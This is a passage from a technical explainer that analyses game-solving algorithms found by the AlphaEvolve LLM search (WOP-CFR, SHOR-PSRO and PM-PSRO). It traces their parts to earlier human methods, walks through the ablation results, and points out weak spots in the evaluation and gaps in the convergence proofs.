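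The single removals would not have predicted this outcome. Removing volatility tracking alone scores −0.029 on the held-out games and removing the boost alone scores −0.204. If the effects simply added up, removing both would score about −0.23, but WOP-CFR scores +0.119. On the training games, WOP-CFR even does slightly better than VAD-CFR with only one of the two removed. (Interquartile means don't add up exactly, but the gap is large.)

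Li and colleagues say this happens because the parts of VAD-CFR work closely together, so removing one disrupts the others. Alternatively, the untested adjustments to the averaging weights may have done harm, and WOP-CFR may benefit from dropping them. Removing only those adjustments from VAD-CFR would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The 14 games are also not fully held-out in this comparison, because Li and colleagues used the results on them to decide which parts to drop, then measured WOP-CFR on the same games. The same three major parts stand out in the training scores, but there was no reason in those scores to remove volatility tracking or the boost, since removing either made the scores worse by a factor of seven or more. The team is unlikely to have fitted WOP-CFR closely to the 14 games, because it made only a few such choices and left the constants unchanged. A fresh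 set of games would still give a fairer estimate of such a small improvement.

### Earlier versions of each part

Li and colleagues call the warm start the "most critical feature discovered by the LLM", but CFR+ already had an averaging delay in 2014. The idea of an exponent goes back further. In *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* (working paper 1999, journal article 2001), Hart and Mas-Colell studied rules that choose each action with probability proportional to a fixed power of its positive regret. They write the power as p − 1, so regret matching has p = 2 and the exponent of 1.5 corresponds to p = 2.5.

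Hart and Mas-Colell proved that with any p above 1, a player's average regret shrinks to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other players do. As p gets closer to 1, the rule gives all actions with positive regret nearly equal probabilities. As p grows, it approaches fictitious play, which always picks the action with the highest regret. The guarantee fails at both extremes. An exponent of 1.5 therefore moves regret matching slightly towards fictitious play while staying within the range the proof covers.

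The same rule had also appeared inside CFR. D'Orazio, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Alternative Function Approximation Parameterizations for Solving Games*, combined it with estimated regrets and tested it on Leduc poker and Goofspiel. They found that power rules did better than an exponential rule when the estimates were accurate. When the regrets are exact and p is at least 2, their bound on the average regret at a single decision is

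2U × √((p − 1) × (A − 1)^(2/p) / T)

where U is the largest possible size of a payoff, A is the number of actions and T is the number of iterations. With two actions, changing p from 2 to 2.5 makes the bound 22% larger. It gets smaller only when there are nine or more actions. Most information sets in the 18 games have far fewer than that, with Blotto's 66 actions as the main exception, so the theory gives little reason to prefer 1.5 in these games. The bound also assumes no discounting or prediction, so it does not apply to WOP-CFR as a whole. The revised version of the paper cites neither of these works on the exponent.

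The table compares each part of WOP-CFR with an earlier human version.

| Part of WOP-CFR | Earlier human version | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 1.5 for discounting positive regret | Brown and Sandholm, 2018 | Nothing |
| Exponent of −0.1 for discounting negative regret | Brown and Sandholm, 2018 | They recommended 0 |
| Discounting combined with prediction | Xu and colleagues, 2024 | They used prediction at full strength and raised negative totals to 0 |
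| Probabilities proportional to a power of regret | Hart and Mas-Colell, 1999 | They did not combine it with discounting or prediction |
| Averaging delay | Tammelin, 2014 | Weights rose gradually from 1 after the delay |
| Averaging weights of t² | Brown and Sandholm, 2018 | Nothing |

WOP-CFR also inherits a drawback of Discounted CFR. Some programs temporarily skip actions with very negative regret, which can reduce computing time and memory by more than a factor of ten in some games. Brown and Sandholm note that skipping works less well when the exponent for negative regret is 0 or lower, because the regret totals of bad actions no longer keep falling. This doesn't matter in the paper's games, which are small, but it may in larger ones.

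The fading prediction is the part most likely to be new. None of the human designs in the comparison reduces the weight of its prediction over time. In Brown and Sandholm's tests, Discounted CFR did worse with prediction at full strength, which may have discouraged people from pursuing the idea. Fading could keep the early benefit of prediction and limit the later harm, but no test of fading by itself is available to confirm this.

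The combination of parts is also new, at least among the algorithms in the comparison. WOP-CFR would be Discounted CFR with a fading prediction and an averaging delay if its exponent for negative regret were 0 and its exponent for probabilities were 1. Li and colleagues report no tests of removing parts from WOP-CFR itself, so this even simpler version might work just as well.

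## PSRO and SHOR-PSRO: the evolved population method

AlphaEvolve's second search was for a better version of PSRO, which builds a population of complete strategies and mixes them. PSRO only needs a way to find a strategy that does well against a given mix of opponents, so it can run on games far too large for CFR's tables. SHOR-PSRO (smoothed hybrid optimistic regret PSRO) builds its population the same way but changes the rule for choosing the mix.

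### The double oracle algorithm

PSRO grew out of the double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003 for planning problems in which an adversary controls the costs. An oracle in this sense is a procedure that returns a best response, and the algorithm uses one for each of two players. It works as follows:

1. Give each player a small set of strategies, often just one.
2. Work out the payoffs when these strategies play one another. The resulting table is the meta-game.
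3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, which gives each player a mix of the strategies found so far.
4. For each player, find a best response to the other's mix among all the strategies in the full game.
5. Add the best responses to the sets and go back to step 2, unless neither earns more than the current mix.

When the algorithm stops, the equilibrium of the meta-game is also an equilibrium of the full game, because the oracles have searched every possible strategy and neither player can gain by switching.

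In rock-paper-scissors, with rock as the only strategy at the start, the algorithm needs three rounds:

| Round | Strategies of each player | Equilibrium of the meta-game | Exploitability in the full game | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Rock | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Paper | 1 | Scissors |
| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 each | 0 | Nothing earns more |

In the second round, the meta-game does not yet include scissors, so both players always choose paper, which beats rock and ties with itself.

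The algorithm had to find every strategy in this game, because the equilibrium uses all three. The algorithm often stops with a meta-game much smaller than the full game, according to *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, but in the worst case it has to rebuild the full game. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a survey of the field by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), mentions a proof that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game if the oracle breaks ties between equally good responses in an unhelpful way.

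Exploitability also doesn't fall steadily. It stayed at 1 in the second round of the example, and in some games it rises until the last round and then drops to zero. This matters for any comparison that stops after a fixed number of rounds, such as the one by Li and colleagues.

### From double oracle to PSRO

In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues developed PSRO from the double oracle algorithm. Marc Lanctot is also one of the AlphaEvolve paper's four authors.

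"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" starts from the problem that agents trained only against one another learn to deal with one particular opponent. In its experiments, pairs of agents learned laser tag, a game in which they try to hit each other with light beams, and then played with agents from separate training runs. With these unfamiliar opponents, they earned 34.2% less on average on a small map and 71.7% less on a harder one. A parallel version of PSRO, which trains each new strategy against a mix of earlier ones, reduced these losses to 5.5% and 15.0%.

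PSRO makes the double oracle algorithm more flexible in three ways. It can use any rule, called a meta-solver, to choose the mix in step 3. It can use an approximate best response, usually a neural network that learns by trial and error. And it can estimate the payoffs in the meta-game by playing the strategies against one another many times. These changes let it handle very large games. DeepMind's StarCraft II program AlphaStar used a similar approach and produced a meta-game with 888 strategies.

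This flexibility makes PSRO less precise. Lanctot and colleagues compared PSRO with a neural-network version of fictitious play on Leduc poker. PSRO's exploitability fell faster at first but then levelled off, and the other method's ended up lower. They suggest this is because PSRO picks one complete strategy before each game, whereas the other method learns a separate mix for each decision, which is important in poker. But PSRO won more against fixed opponents, including weak ones.

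### The human-designed meta-solvers

Li and colleagues compared SHOR-PSRO with five meta-solvers, which differ mainly in how much weight they give to strategies that look bad in the current meta-game.

The uniform rule gives every strategy the same weight, so it does not need the payoff table. *Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) points out that this rule turns PSRO into fictitious play. It can be slow because it ignores how well the strategies do. In rock-paper-scissors, with rock and paper in the population, paper earns 0.5 against an even mix of the two, scissors earns 0 and rock loses 0.5. PSRO therefore adds a second copy of paper. Scissors becomes as good a response as paper only after this addition.

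The Nash rule uses an equilibrium of the meta-game, as the double oracle algorithm does. In a two-player zero-sum game, a computer can find one by linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (2026) describes this approach. For the first player, the problem is to maximize v subject to

Σₖ xₖ × M(k, j) ≥ v for every strategy j of the second player

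where xₖ is the weight of the first player's strategy k, M(k, j) is its payoff against j, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The solution is the mix with the best guaranteed payoff within the meta-game.

PSRO with the Nash rule eventually reaches an equilibrium in a finite game, provided that the oracle finds an improvement whenever one exists. But the equilibrium often gives many strategies no weight, so the next best response may do very badly against them. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024), another survey, reports ample evidence that responding to a Nash equilibrium isn't always the best way to find useful strategies. The linear program works only for two players, so Li and colleagues used this baseline only in two-player games.

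Projected replicator dynamics, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced along with PSRO, keeps every strategy in use. It borrows a formula from evolutionary biology, in which a strategy spreads if it does better than the population as a whole:

rate of change of xₖ = xₖ × (payoff of strategy k − payoff of the current mix)

The method applies this formula in small steps. If a weight falls below γ/n, where n is the number of strategies and γ is a setting, the method moves the mix to the nearest one that meets this minimum. In tests of the parallel version on Leduc poker, γ = 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability. With ten strategies, that setting gives each one a weight of at least 4%. The minimum makes each new best response face a wider range of opponents, but it also prevents the mix from matching an equilibrium that leaves some strategies out.

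AlphaRank models players who keep switching to strategies that do better against their current opponents, and weights each strategy by how often it appears in the long run. Unlike Nash equilibrium, it gives a unique answer in games with many players, but the calculation must track combinations of strategies, and their number grows quickly with the number of players. The convergence proof for PSRO with AlphaRank requires a special kind of best response. Li and colleagues used ordinary best responses with all the meta-solvers, so the proof does not cover their test.

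The last baseline applies regret matching to the meta-game, treating the choice of a strategy from the population as a single decision. Li and colleagues ran it for 10,000 steps in every PSRO iteration. It works with any number of players, and in two-player zero-sum games its average mix approaches a Nash equilibrium. With more players, as with CFR, this convergence is not guaranteed.

### One mix for training and another for evaluation

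AlphaEvolve wrote separate meta-solvers for the training mix, which determines the next best response, and the evaluation mix, whose exploitability researchers measure. Standard PSRO typically uses one meta-solver for both.

The evaluation mix can greatly affect exploitability even if the population stays the same. Suppose both players have only rock and paper. The table gives the exploitability of three ways of mixing them.

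| Evaluation mix | Rock | Paper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of the meta-game | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Uniform | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Least exploitable mix | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The Nash rule does worst here because it protects the players only against strategies already in the population. The least exploitable mix also accounts for scissors. Finding it requires searching the full game, which is difficult in general but feasible in two-player zero-sum games.

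A mix of strategies can be easy to exploit and still be good to train against. Always choosing paper is very exploitable, but training against it leads PSRO to add scissors. An even mix of rock and paper is less exploitable, but the best response to it is paper, which PSRO already has.

### SHOR-PSRO's inner loop

SHOR-PSRO contains a small learning algorithm that runs for thousands of steps in each PSRO iteration. The algorithm starts by giving every strategy in the population the same weight. The players then update their mixes in turn, so the second player responds to the first player's new mix. AlphaEvolve started this search from the uniform rule, which has no learning loop, so the language model chose the alternating updates.

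For each player, one step of the loop goes as follows:

1. Compute the expected payoff u(k) of every strategy k in the population against the other players' current mixes.
2. Subtract the plain average of these payoffs: g(k) = u(k) − (1/n) × Σⱼ u(j).
3. Apply momentum: 1.5 × g(k) − 0.5 × (the previous g(k)).
4. Add a diversity bonus of c × (1 − current weight of k), which favours strategies with little weight.
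5. Divide all the values by the largest of them, ignoring signs, so that the largest has size 1.
6. Add the values to running totals and raise negative totals to 0, as in CFR+.
7. Give each strategy a weight proportional to its total, or equal weights if all the totals are zero.
8. Blend this mix with a second one, in which the weight of k is proportional to exp(u(k)/τ).

The second mix is a softmax, a common way of turning scores into probabilities. It gives the most weight to the strategy with the highest payoff. The weights are similar when the temperature τ is high, and lowering τ shifts weight towards the best strategy until it has nearly all the weight.

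The next table shows one step with made-up numbers, for a player with three strategies in the third PSRO iteration. The current weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the previous centred payoffs were 0.1, 0.2 and −0.3, and the running totals are 6, 2 and 0.5. At this stage c is 0.048, τ is 0.48 and the softmax's weight in the blend is 0.29.

| Quantity | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
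| Payoff | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| After subtracting the average of 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| After momentum | 0.40 | 0.05 | −0.45 |
| After the diversity bonus | 0.41 | 0.09 | −0.41 |
| After normalization | 1 | 0.21 | −0.98 |
| New running total | 7 | 2.21 | 0 |
| Weight from the totals | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Weight from the softmax | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Next mix | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

Strategy C has a total of zero, but blending keeps it in the mix.

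Momentum has nearly the same effect as the prediction in Predictive CFR+. Each step adds an extra half of the latest centred payoff, and the next step takes it away again. The running total therefore contains every centred payoff once, plus an extra half of the latest. (This is exact only without the floor at zero and the normalization, because each step usually divides by a different number.)

According to a comment in the code, normalization is meant to make the algorithm independent of the scale of the payoffs, but it only partly does so. If every payoff were 100 times as large, the diversity bonus would become negligible, because the code adds it before dividing. The softmax would also give almost all its weight to the best strategy, as though the temperature were 100 times lower. SHOR-PSRO therefore shares a weakness with VAD-CFR, because the constants in both suit games with small payoffs.

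### The step that resembles regret matching

In the source code, the part of the loop that turns the running totals into weights is named Optimistic Regret Matching+, and the variable that holds the totals is named for cumulative regrets, although the totals do not contain regrets.

As in CFR, a regret would subtract what the player's current mix earns:

r(k) = u(k) − Σⱼ x(j) × u(j)

Here x(j) is the current weight of strategy j. SHOR-PSRO leaves these weights out and subtracts the plain average over the population:

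g(k) = u(k) − (1/n) × Σⱼ u(j)

In the example above, the current mix earns 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.39, while the plain average is 0.2. Strategy B earns 0.3, so its regret is −0.09 but its centred payoff is +0.1. Regret matching would reduce B's total because the current mix already earns more than B. SHOR-PSRO increases it because B earns more than the population's average. The two formulas agree when a player's strategies all have equal weights, as in the first step, but they generally differ after that.

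The choice of baseline matters because step 6 cuts off negative totals, and the baseline helps determine which totals are negative. (Changing it would not affect a softmax, which depends only on the differences between payoffs.) The standard guarantee for regret matching therefore does not apply to this loop, even without the diversity bonus and the blending.

### Schedules

Three settings of the training solver change during the run. In PSRO iteration i, each one has the value

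initial value × (1 − i/75) + final value × i/75

until iteration 75, after which it stays at its final value.

| Setting | Initial value | Iteration 25 | Iteration 50 | Iteration 75 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the softmax in the blend | 0.3 | 0.217 | 0.133 | 0.05 |
| Temperature | 0.5 | 0.337 | 0.173 | 0.01 |
| Diversity bonus | 0.05 | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.001 |

The training mix therefore starts spread out and becomes more selective as the population grows. With rock and paper in the population, for example, SHOR-PSRO's training mix in the second iteration would be about 97% paper and 3% rock. The best response is still scissors, as under the Nash rule, but the oracle now computes it against a mix that includes some rock.

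The schedules' 75-iteration length, like the 500-iteration delay in VAD-CFR, suits the length of the test. AlphaEvolve scored PSRO programs after 100 iterations, so the final settings apply to roughly the last quarter of a test run. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the schedules would end within the first tenth.

Researchers had already tried similar ways of keeping the training mix broad. In 2019, Wang and others combined the Nash mix with a uniform one, and Wright and others blended in earlier training mixes, as Bighashdel and colleagues recount. Wang and Wellman's 2023 method stops replicator dynamics before it reaches an equilibrium of the meta-game, which also prevents PSRO from concentrating on too few opponents. SHOR-PSRO adds a particular combination of such ideas, with a schedule for each.

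### The evaluation solver

The evaluation solver runs the same inner loop with different settings.

| Setting | Training solver | Evaluation solver |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with one strategy per player | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Extra steps for each further strategy | 20 | 50 |
| Maximum number of steps | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Momentum | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Diversity bonus | 0.05 to 0.001 | 0 |
| Weight of the softmax | 0.3 to 0.05 | 0.01 |
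| Temperature | 0.5 to 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Result | Average of all the mixes | Last mix |

The two solvers have 18 numerical settings in total. At least two, the maximum numbers of training and evaluation steps, had no effect in the experiments. A population would need about 200 strategies to reach the training maximum and about 140 to reach the evaluation maximum, but a run of 100 iterations produces only about 100 per player.

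Returning the last mix is unusual for evaluation, because regret matching's guarantee covers only the average. According to a comment in the code, the last mix gives a more "reactive" estimate of exploitability. The training solver returns the average for stability, although an accurate equilibrium matters less in training.

The evaluation solver also works only with the payoff table and doesn't look for the least exploitable mix, although the ready-made functions in the prompt would have allowed it to. If the only strategies were rock and paper, SHOR-PSRO would choose paper almost always and have an exploitability of about 1, like the Nash rule.

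SHOR-PSRO does a lot of computation in each iteration. With 100 strategies per player, the training solver takes about 3,000 steps and the evaluation solver about 13,000, compared with 10,000 for the regret matching baseline. In a two-player game these steps take little time because each player's payoff table has only 10,000 entries. In four-player Kuhn poker each table has 100 million, and every update goes through one player's whole table. The results compare the methods by number of PSRO iterations, so they do not reflect this extra computation.

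### Exact best responses and payoffs

In large games, finding the best responses usually takes more computation than any other part of PSRO. *Self-adaptive PSRO* (2024) describes the usual procedure, in which a neural network trains for a set number of updates against opponents drawn from the current mix. *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that this takes a lot of data and may not produce a good response, especially in complex games. The meta-game payoffs are also uncertain because they come from a limited number of simulated games.

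Li and colleagues removed both sources of error by computing best responses and payoffs exactly. The best response divides probability equally among equally good actions, and each run starts from a strategy that picks all actions with equal probability. Differences between the results therefore come from the meta-solvers, not from luck in training the responses.

These conditions are simpler than those PSRO was designed for, and they may put some of the human meta-solvers at a disadvantage. Projected replicator dynamics, for instance, exposes a learning agent to varied opponents, which makes the strategies it learns more stable. An exact best response doesn't benefit in this way because the program calculates it directly. Li and colleagues plan to extend their work to deep reinforcement learning, but the current results do not show whether SHOR-PSRO would still outperform the human meta-solvers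 with approximate responses.

### Results

The first version of the paper reported that SHOR-PSRO did at least as well as the best baseline on 8 of 11 games. In the revised version, it has the lowest exploitability after 100 iterations on 12 of 18 games and is in the top three on all 18. Fourteen of the 18 games were held out, so at least 8 of the 12 were held-out games. VAD-CFR led more consistently, coming first on 15 games.

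A top-three place is also easier to achieve here, because SHOR-PSRO had only five competitors in two-player games and four in the three games with more players, where the linear program does not apply.

Li and colleagues report that in three-player Kuhn poker, a training game, SHOR-PSRO gets exploitability below 0.001 much sooner than projected replicator dynamics or regret matching. On three-player Leduc poker, a held-out game, it matches or beats the best baseline. It has a clear advantage on six-sided Liar's Dice, where VAD-CFR only matched older designs.

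In the revised version, Li and colleagues tested SHOR-PSRO on random games in which every player makes a single choice. They generated 1,000 games for each combination of three to five players and various numbers of actions, and adjusted the payoffs to sum to zero across the players. SHOR-PSRO beat all the baselines in every combination, with both Gaussian and uniform payoffs. This is good evidence that its success did not depend on features of the card and dice games.

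The test excludes random two-player games on the grounds that linear programming solves them exactly and would win trivially. It therefore covers only games where the Nash baseline is unavailable and none of the methods is sure to approach a Nash equilibrium.

The newest of the five PSRO baselines dates from 2020, whereas the CFR comparison included much newer designs. Bighashdel and colleagues list several later meta-solvers that the PSRO comparison omits. One of them, anytime PSRO, uses the least exploitable mix of the current population, so in two-player zero-sum games its exploitability never rises as the population grows.

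The results also measure the quality of the population and of the evaluation mix together, so SHOR-PSRO's lead over the uniform rule could come from either. In the standard approach, PSRO with the uniform rule must be evaluated with a uniform mix, which includes every poor strategy from the start of the run. SHOR-PSRO can build its population with one solver and then use another, for up to 13,000 steps, to choose a good mix from it.

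According to Bighashdel and colleagues, Wang and Wellman argued in 2022 that such comparisons can be misleading. They recommend using the same evaluation rule for every population, and suggest the least exploitable mix. A simpler check would be to apply SHOR-PSRO's evaluation solver to every baseline's population. If the differences disappeared, AlphaEvolve would have found a better way to choose from a population but not to build one.

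## Which parts of SHOR-PSRO matter, and the simpler PM-PSRO

SHOR-PSRO's two solvers have 18 numerical settings between them, but most of its special features make little difference on new games. In the revised version of their paper, Li and colleagues altered the algorithm in nine ways and measured how each change affected exploitability. They also wrote Projection Matching PSRO (PM-PSRO), which has one solver with two settings and does slightly better than SHOR-PSRO on the held-out games.

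### Nine alterations to SHOR-PSRO

The scores use the same scale as those for VAD-CFR, so a negative score means the alteration made the strategies more exploitable. The number after each score is the altered algorithm's exploitability as a multiple of SHOR-PSRO's.

| Altered algorithm | 4 training games | 14 held-out games | All 18 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax only, without the regret-style loop | −2.292 (196) | −1.268 (19) | −1.525 (33) |
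| Evaluation solver also used for training | −0.584 (3.8) | −0.541 (3.5) | −0.557 (3.6) |
| Same number of inner steps for any population size | −0.070 (1.17) | −0.031 (1.07) | −0.038 (1.09) |
| No normalization | +0.012 (0.97) | −0.017 (1.04) | −0.012 (1.03) |
| No momentum | −0.018 (1.04) | −0.016 (1.04) | −0.017 (1.04) |
| No diversity bonus | −0.015 (1.04) | +0.012 (0.97) | +0.007 (0.98) |
| No schedules | −0.104 (1.27) | +0.016 (0.96) | +0.013 (0.97) |
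| No softmax | −0.069 (1.17) | +0.020 (0.95) | +0.012 (0.97) |
| Training solver also used for evaluation | +0.224 (0.60) | +0.021 (0.95) | +0.048 (0.90) |
| PM-PSRO | −0.038 (1.09) | +0.059 (0.87) | +0.032 (0.93) |

Removing the regret-style loop, which keeps a running total for each strategy, hurts performance by far the most. That leaves the softmax, which uses only the payoffs against the opponents' latest mixes. The players' mixes can then cycle, and their average over a cycle need not be close to an equilibrium.

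Seven of the nine alterations change exploitability on the held-out games by 7% or less. If exploitability is proportional to 1/i, where i is the number of PSRO iterations, a 5% difference corresponds to about five iterations out of 100. The algorithms use no random numbers, so these small differences don't come from random variation between runs, but a different selection of games could easily reverse them.

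In the first version of the paper, Li and colleagues gave the softmax much of the credit for SHOR-PSRO's results. They named blending as the likely reason for its speed on Kuhn poker and its lead on six-sided Liar's Dice. The removal test gives this limited support. Without the softmax, exploitability is 17% higher on the training games, which include three-player Kuhn poker, but about 5% lower on the held-out games, which include six-sided Liar's Dice. The softmax could still help on six-sided Liar's Dice, since the held-out score is an average over several games.

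The first version also presented the schedules as a way to move automatically from exploring new strategies to refining an equilibrium. To test them, Li and colleagues fixed the softmax weight, temperature and diversity bonus at their final values from the start. This raised exploitability by 27% on the training games but lowered it by 4% on the held-out games. The search probably fitted the schedules to the training games, although the 27% figure depends on only two games.

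### Separate solvers for training and evaluation

Two of the alterations make SHOR-PSRO use the same solver for both jobs. They have very different effects.

Using the training solver for evaluation leaves the population exactly as it was. The new mix is 5% less exploitable on the held-out games and 40% less on the training games. In the first version, Li and colleagues had argued that a separate evaluation solver keeps "exploration noise" out of the measurement, but the supposedly noisy solver gives the better result. The search also seems to have missed a simple improvement on its own training games. (AlphaEvolve's average score used unscaled exploitabilities, so it may not have registered as one.)

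Training with the evaluation solver produces a different population and makes exploitability on the held-out games 3.5 times as high. The evaluation solver has no diversity bonus or schedules, but removing either one alone from the training solver does little harm. The more likely cause is that the evaluation solver returns the last mix of its inner loop, whereas the training solver returns the average of all the mixes.

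With regret matching, the last mix can be far from an equilibrium even when the average mix is close. In *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret-Matching Algorithms in Games*, Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023) ran four versions on a game with three strategies per player and a single equilibrium. In three of them, including one with alternating updates and one with prediction, the last mix still had a total exploitability of around 0.1 after 100,000 steps. The version that combined alternating updates with prediction converged quickly.

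SHOR-PSRO's evaluation solver uses alternating updates and a weak form of prediction, but it doesn't accumulate true regrets, so these results only suggest what might be going wrong. A more reliable last mix is possible, since *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?* (2026) proves that a variant called IREG-PRM+ converges to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with a finite payoff table.

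These two tests are more informative than comparisons in which each method has its own evaluation rule. Wang, Ma and Wellman (2021), in *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, give a small example of how such comparisons mislead. Two players choose among three strategies with these payoffs for the row player:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −0.1 | −3 |
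| Second | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | −2 | 0 |

PSRO starts with the first strategy and adds the third under both the uniform rule and the Nash rule. The uniform mix of these two strategies has an exploitability of 1.5, while the Nash mix, which always plays the third strategy, has an exploitability of 2. The uniform rule therefore appears to be ahead, although both rules have produced the same population. In the next round, the Nash rule leads PSRO to add the second strategy, which is the game's solution, while the uniform rule leads it to add only another copy of the third.

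The two tests indicate that the choice of training solver matters much more in SHOR-PSRO than the choice of evaluation solver. They don't show how much each solver contributes to SHOR-PSRO's lead over the human-designed meta-solvers, because Li and colleagues did not swap solvers between SHOR-PSRO and those methods.

### PM-PSRO in full

PM-PSRO keeps the running totals, the averaging and the longer inner loop for larger populations. It drops momentum, the diversity bonus, normalization, the softmax and all the schedules. Its code has only one solver class, which supplies the mix for both training and evaluation.

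In each PSRO iteration, every strategy in a player's population starts with a total G of zero and the same weight as the others. The players then take turns. A player with n strategies does the following at each step:

1. Compute the expected payoff u(k) of every strategy k against the other players' current mixes.
2. Subtract the plain average: g(k) = u(k) − (1/n) × Σⱼ u(j).
3. Add the result to the running total: G(k) = previous G(k) + g(k).
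4. Set the new weights: x(k) = max(G(k), 0) / Σⱼ max(G(j), 0).

If all the totals are zero, the strategies get equal weights. The loop runs for 1,000 + 20 × (n − 1) steps and returns the weights averaged over all steps.

With 100 strategies per player, this comes to 2,980 steps, about as many as SHOR-PSRO's training solver takes and far fewer than its evaluation solver or the regret matching baseline takes. A longer inner loop therefore does not explain PM-PSRO's results.

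PM-PSRO also stores negative totals, whereas SHOR-PSRO raises them to zero. A strategy that does badly in the early steps in PM-PSRO must therefore make up the whole deficit before it gets any weight, as in the original CFR. None of the nine alterations tests this change, so its effect is unknown.

Like WOP-CFR, PM-PSRO does not depend on the units of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies every total by 100 but leaves the weights unchanged. SHOR-PSRO's normalization step only partly removed the dependence on units.

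PM-PSRO's exploitability is 13% lower than SHOR-PSRO's on the held-out games and 9% higher on the training games. As with WOP-CFR, the researchers could see the held-out scores when they decided what to drop, so the 13% may slightly overstate the improvement. Over all 18 games, SHOR-PSRO with its training solver in both roles scores +0.048, better than PM-PSRO's +0.032. The main reason to prefer PM-PSRO is that it does about as well with such a short algorithm.

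### The link to the projection dynamic

The name "projection matching" refers to the subtraction in step 2. A player's weights always add up to 1, so any changes to them must add up to zero. Payoffs of 1, 0.9 and 0 add up to 1.9, so they can't be used directly as changes. Subtracting their average gives the closest set of numbers that adds up to zero, which is about 0.37, 0.27 and −0.63. In geometry, finding this closest point is called a projection.

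SHOR-PSRO already contained the same subtraction, in code named after regret matching. The new name is more accurate, but PM-PSRO differs in an important way from the established method it resembles.

*The Projection Dynamic and the Geometry of Population Games* (Lahkar and Sandholm, 2008) studies the projection dynamic, a model in which large numbers of people gradually switch between strategies. Nagurney and Zhang introduced the model in transportation science in 1997. While every strategy is in use, each one's share of the population changes at a rate equal to its payoff minus the unweighted average of all the strategies' payoffs.

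A strategy's share can't fall below zero, so the projection dynamic uses a different rule once a share reaches zero. It leaves an unused strategy out of the average payoff as long as that strategy earns less than the average of the strategies in use. If its payoff rises above that average, the strategy comes back into use. Lahkar and Sandholm prove that, with this adjustment, the shares stop changing only at a Nash equilibrium.

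Suppose strategies A, B and C always pay 1, 0.9 and 0, and each starts with a third of the population. C's share falls at a rate of 0.63 and reaches zero after about half a unit of time. A and B have an average payoff of 0.95, so A's share then grows at a rate of 0.05 and B's shrinks at the same rate. After 10 units of time, everyone uses A, the best strategy.

PM-PSRO keeps C in the average permanently. The average stays at 0.63, B's payoff of 0.9 stays above it, and B never disappears.

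### An example with fixed payoffs

PM-PSRO and regret matching both keep the strategies whose accumulated payoff exceeds a threshold. The threshold is the population's average payoff in PM-PSRO and the payoff actually earned in regret matching. With the same three fixed payoffs, C's weight is zero throughout, and the two rules give A and B the following weights.

| Step | PM-PSRO: A | PM-PSRO: B | Regret matching: A | Regret matching: B |
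|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |

The rules give the same result at first because the starting weights are equal, so the player's payoff equals the plain average. Regret matching then raises its threshold as the player earns more, and B soon falls below it. In PM-PSRO, the totals for A and B grow by 0.37 and 0.27 at every step, so their proportions never change.

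PM-PSRO's mix earns 0.58 × 1 + 0.42 × 0.9 ≈ 0.958 per step, while always choosing A would earn 1. The regret for not choosing A therefore grows by 0.042 per step and reaches about 42 after 1,000 steps. Under regret matching, this regret stops growing at 0.48.

The usual proof of convergence therefore does not apply to PM-PSRO. As Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki set out in *Virtual Double Oracle*, the proof requires both players' average regret per step to shrink to zero, but in PM-PSRO it can stay above zero forever.

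The problem can occur in an actual zero-sum game. Suppose the first player has three strategies, with payoffs of 1, 0.9 and 0 whatever the second player does. PM-PSRO's loop then has an exploitability of 0.021, averaged over the two players, no matter how long it runs.

The result depends on C even though the player never uses it. Without C in the population, the average would be 0.95 and PM-PSRO would choose A every time. This matters in PSRO because the population always includes its starting strategy, which may be very poor.

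PM-PSRO has a related problem with equilibria that mix strategies in unequal proportions. Suppose an equilibrium of the meta-game uses strategy A one third of the time and strategy B two thirds of the time, and strategy C, also in the population, earns less. A and B have the same payoff at equilibrium, so their totals grow at the same rate and their weights drift towards equality. PM-PSRO therefore cannot stay at such an equilibrium even if it starts there.

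PSRO as a whole can avoid some of these failures. In the example with fixed payoffs, the best response is always A, so PSRO would never add B unless it started with B. In other games, a strategy may enter the population as a best response to an early mix and later become slightly worse than the best available. PM-PSRO could then keep giving it too much weight.

Li and colleagues tested PM-PSRO but did not prove that it converges. Their rule can fail even in a very simple game, so a general proof for the inner loop would require changing the rule. The good results on the 18 games they tested don't rule out poor results on others.

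### Why an inexact solver might still work well

PSRO does not need an exact equilibrium of the meta-game to find useful strategies. The survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* discusses Wang and Wellman's 2023 method, which accepts some regret within the meta-game in exchange for less regret in the full game. The method seems to perform robustly compared with other meta-solvers.

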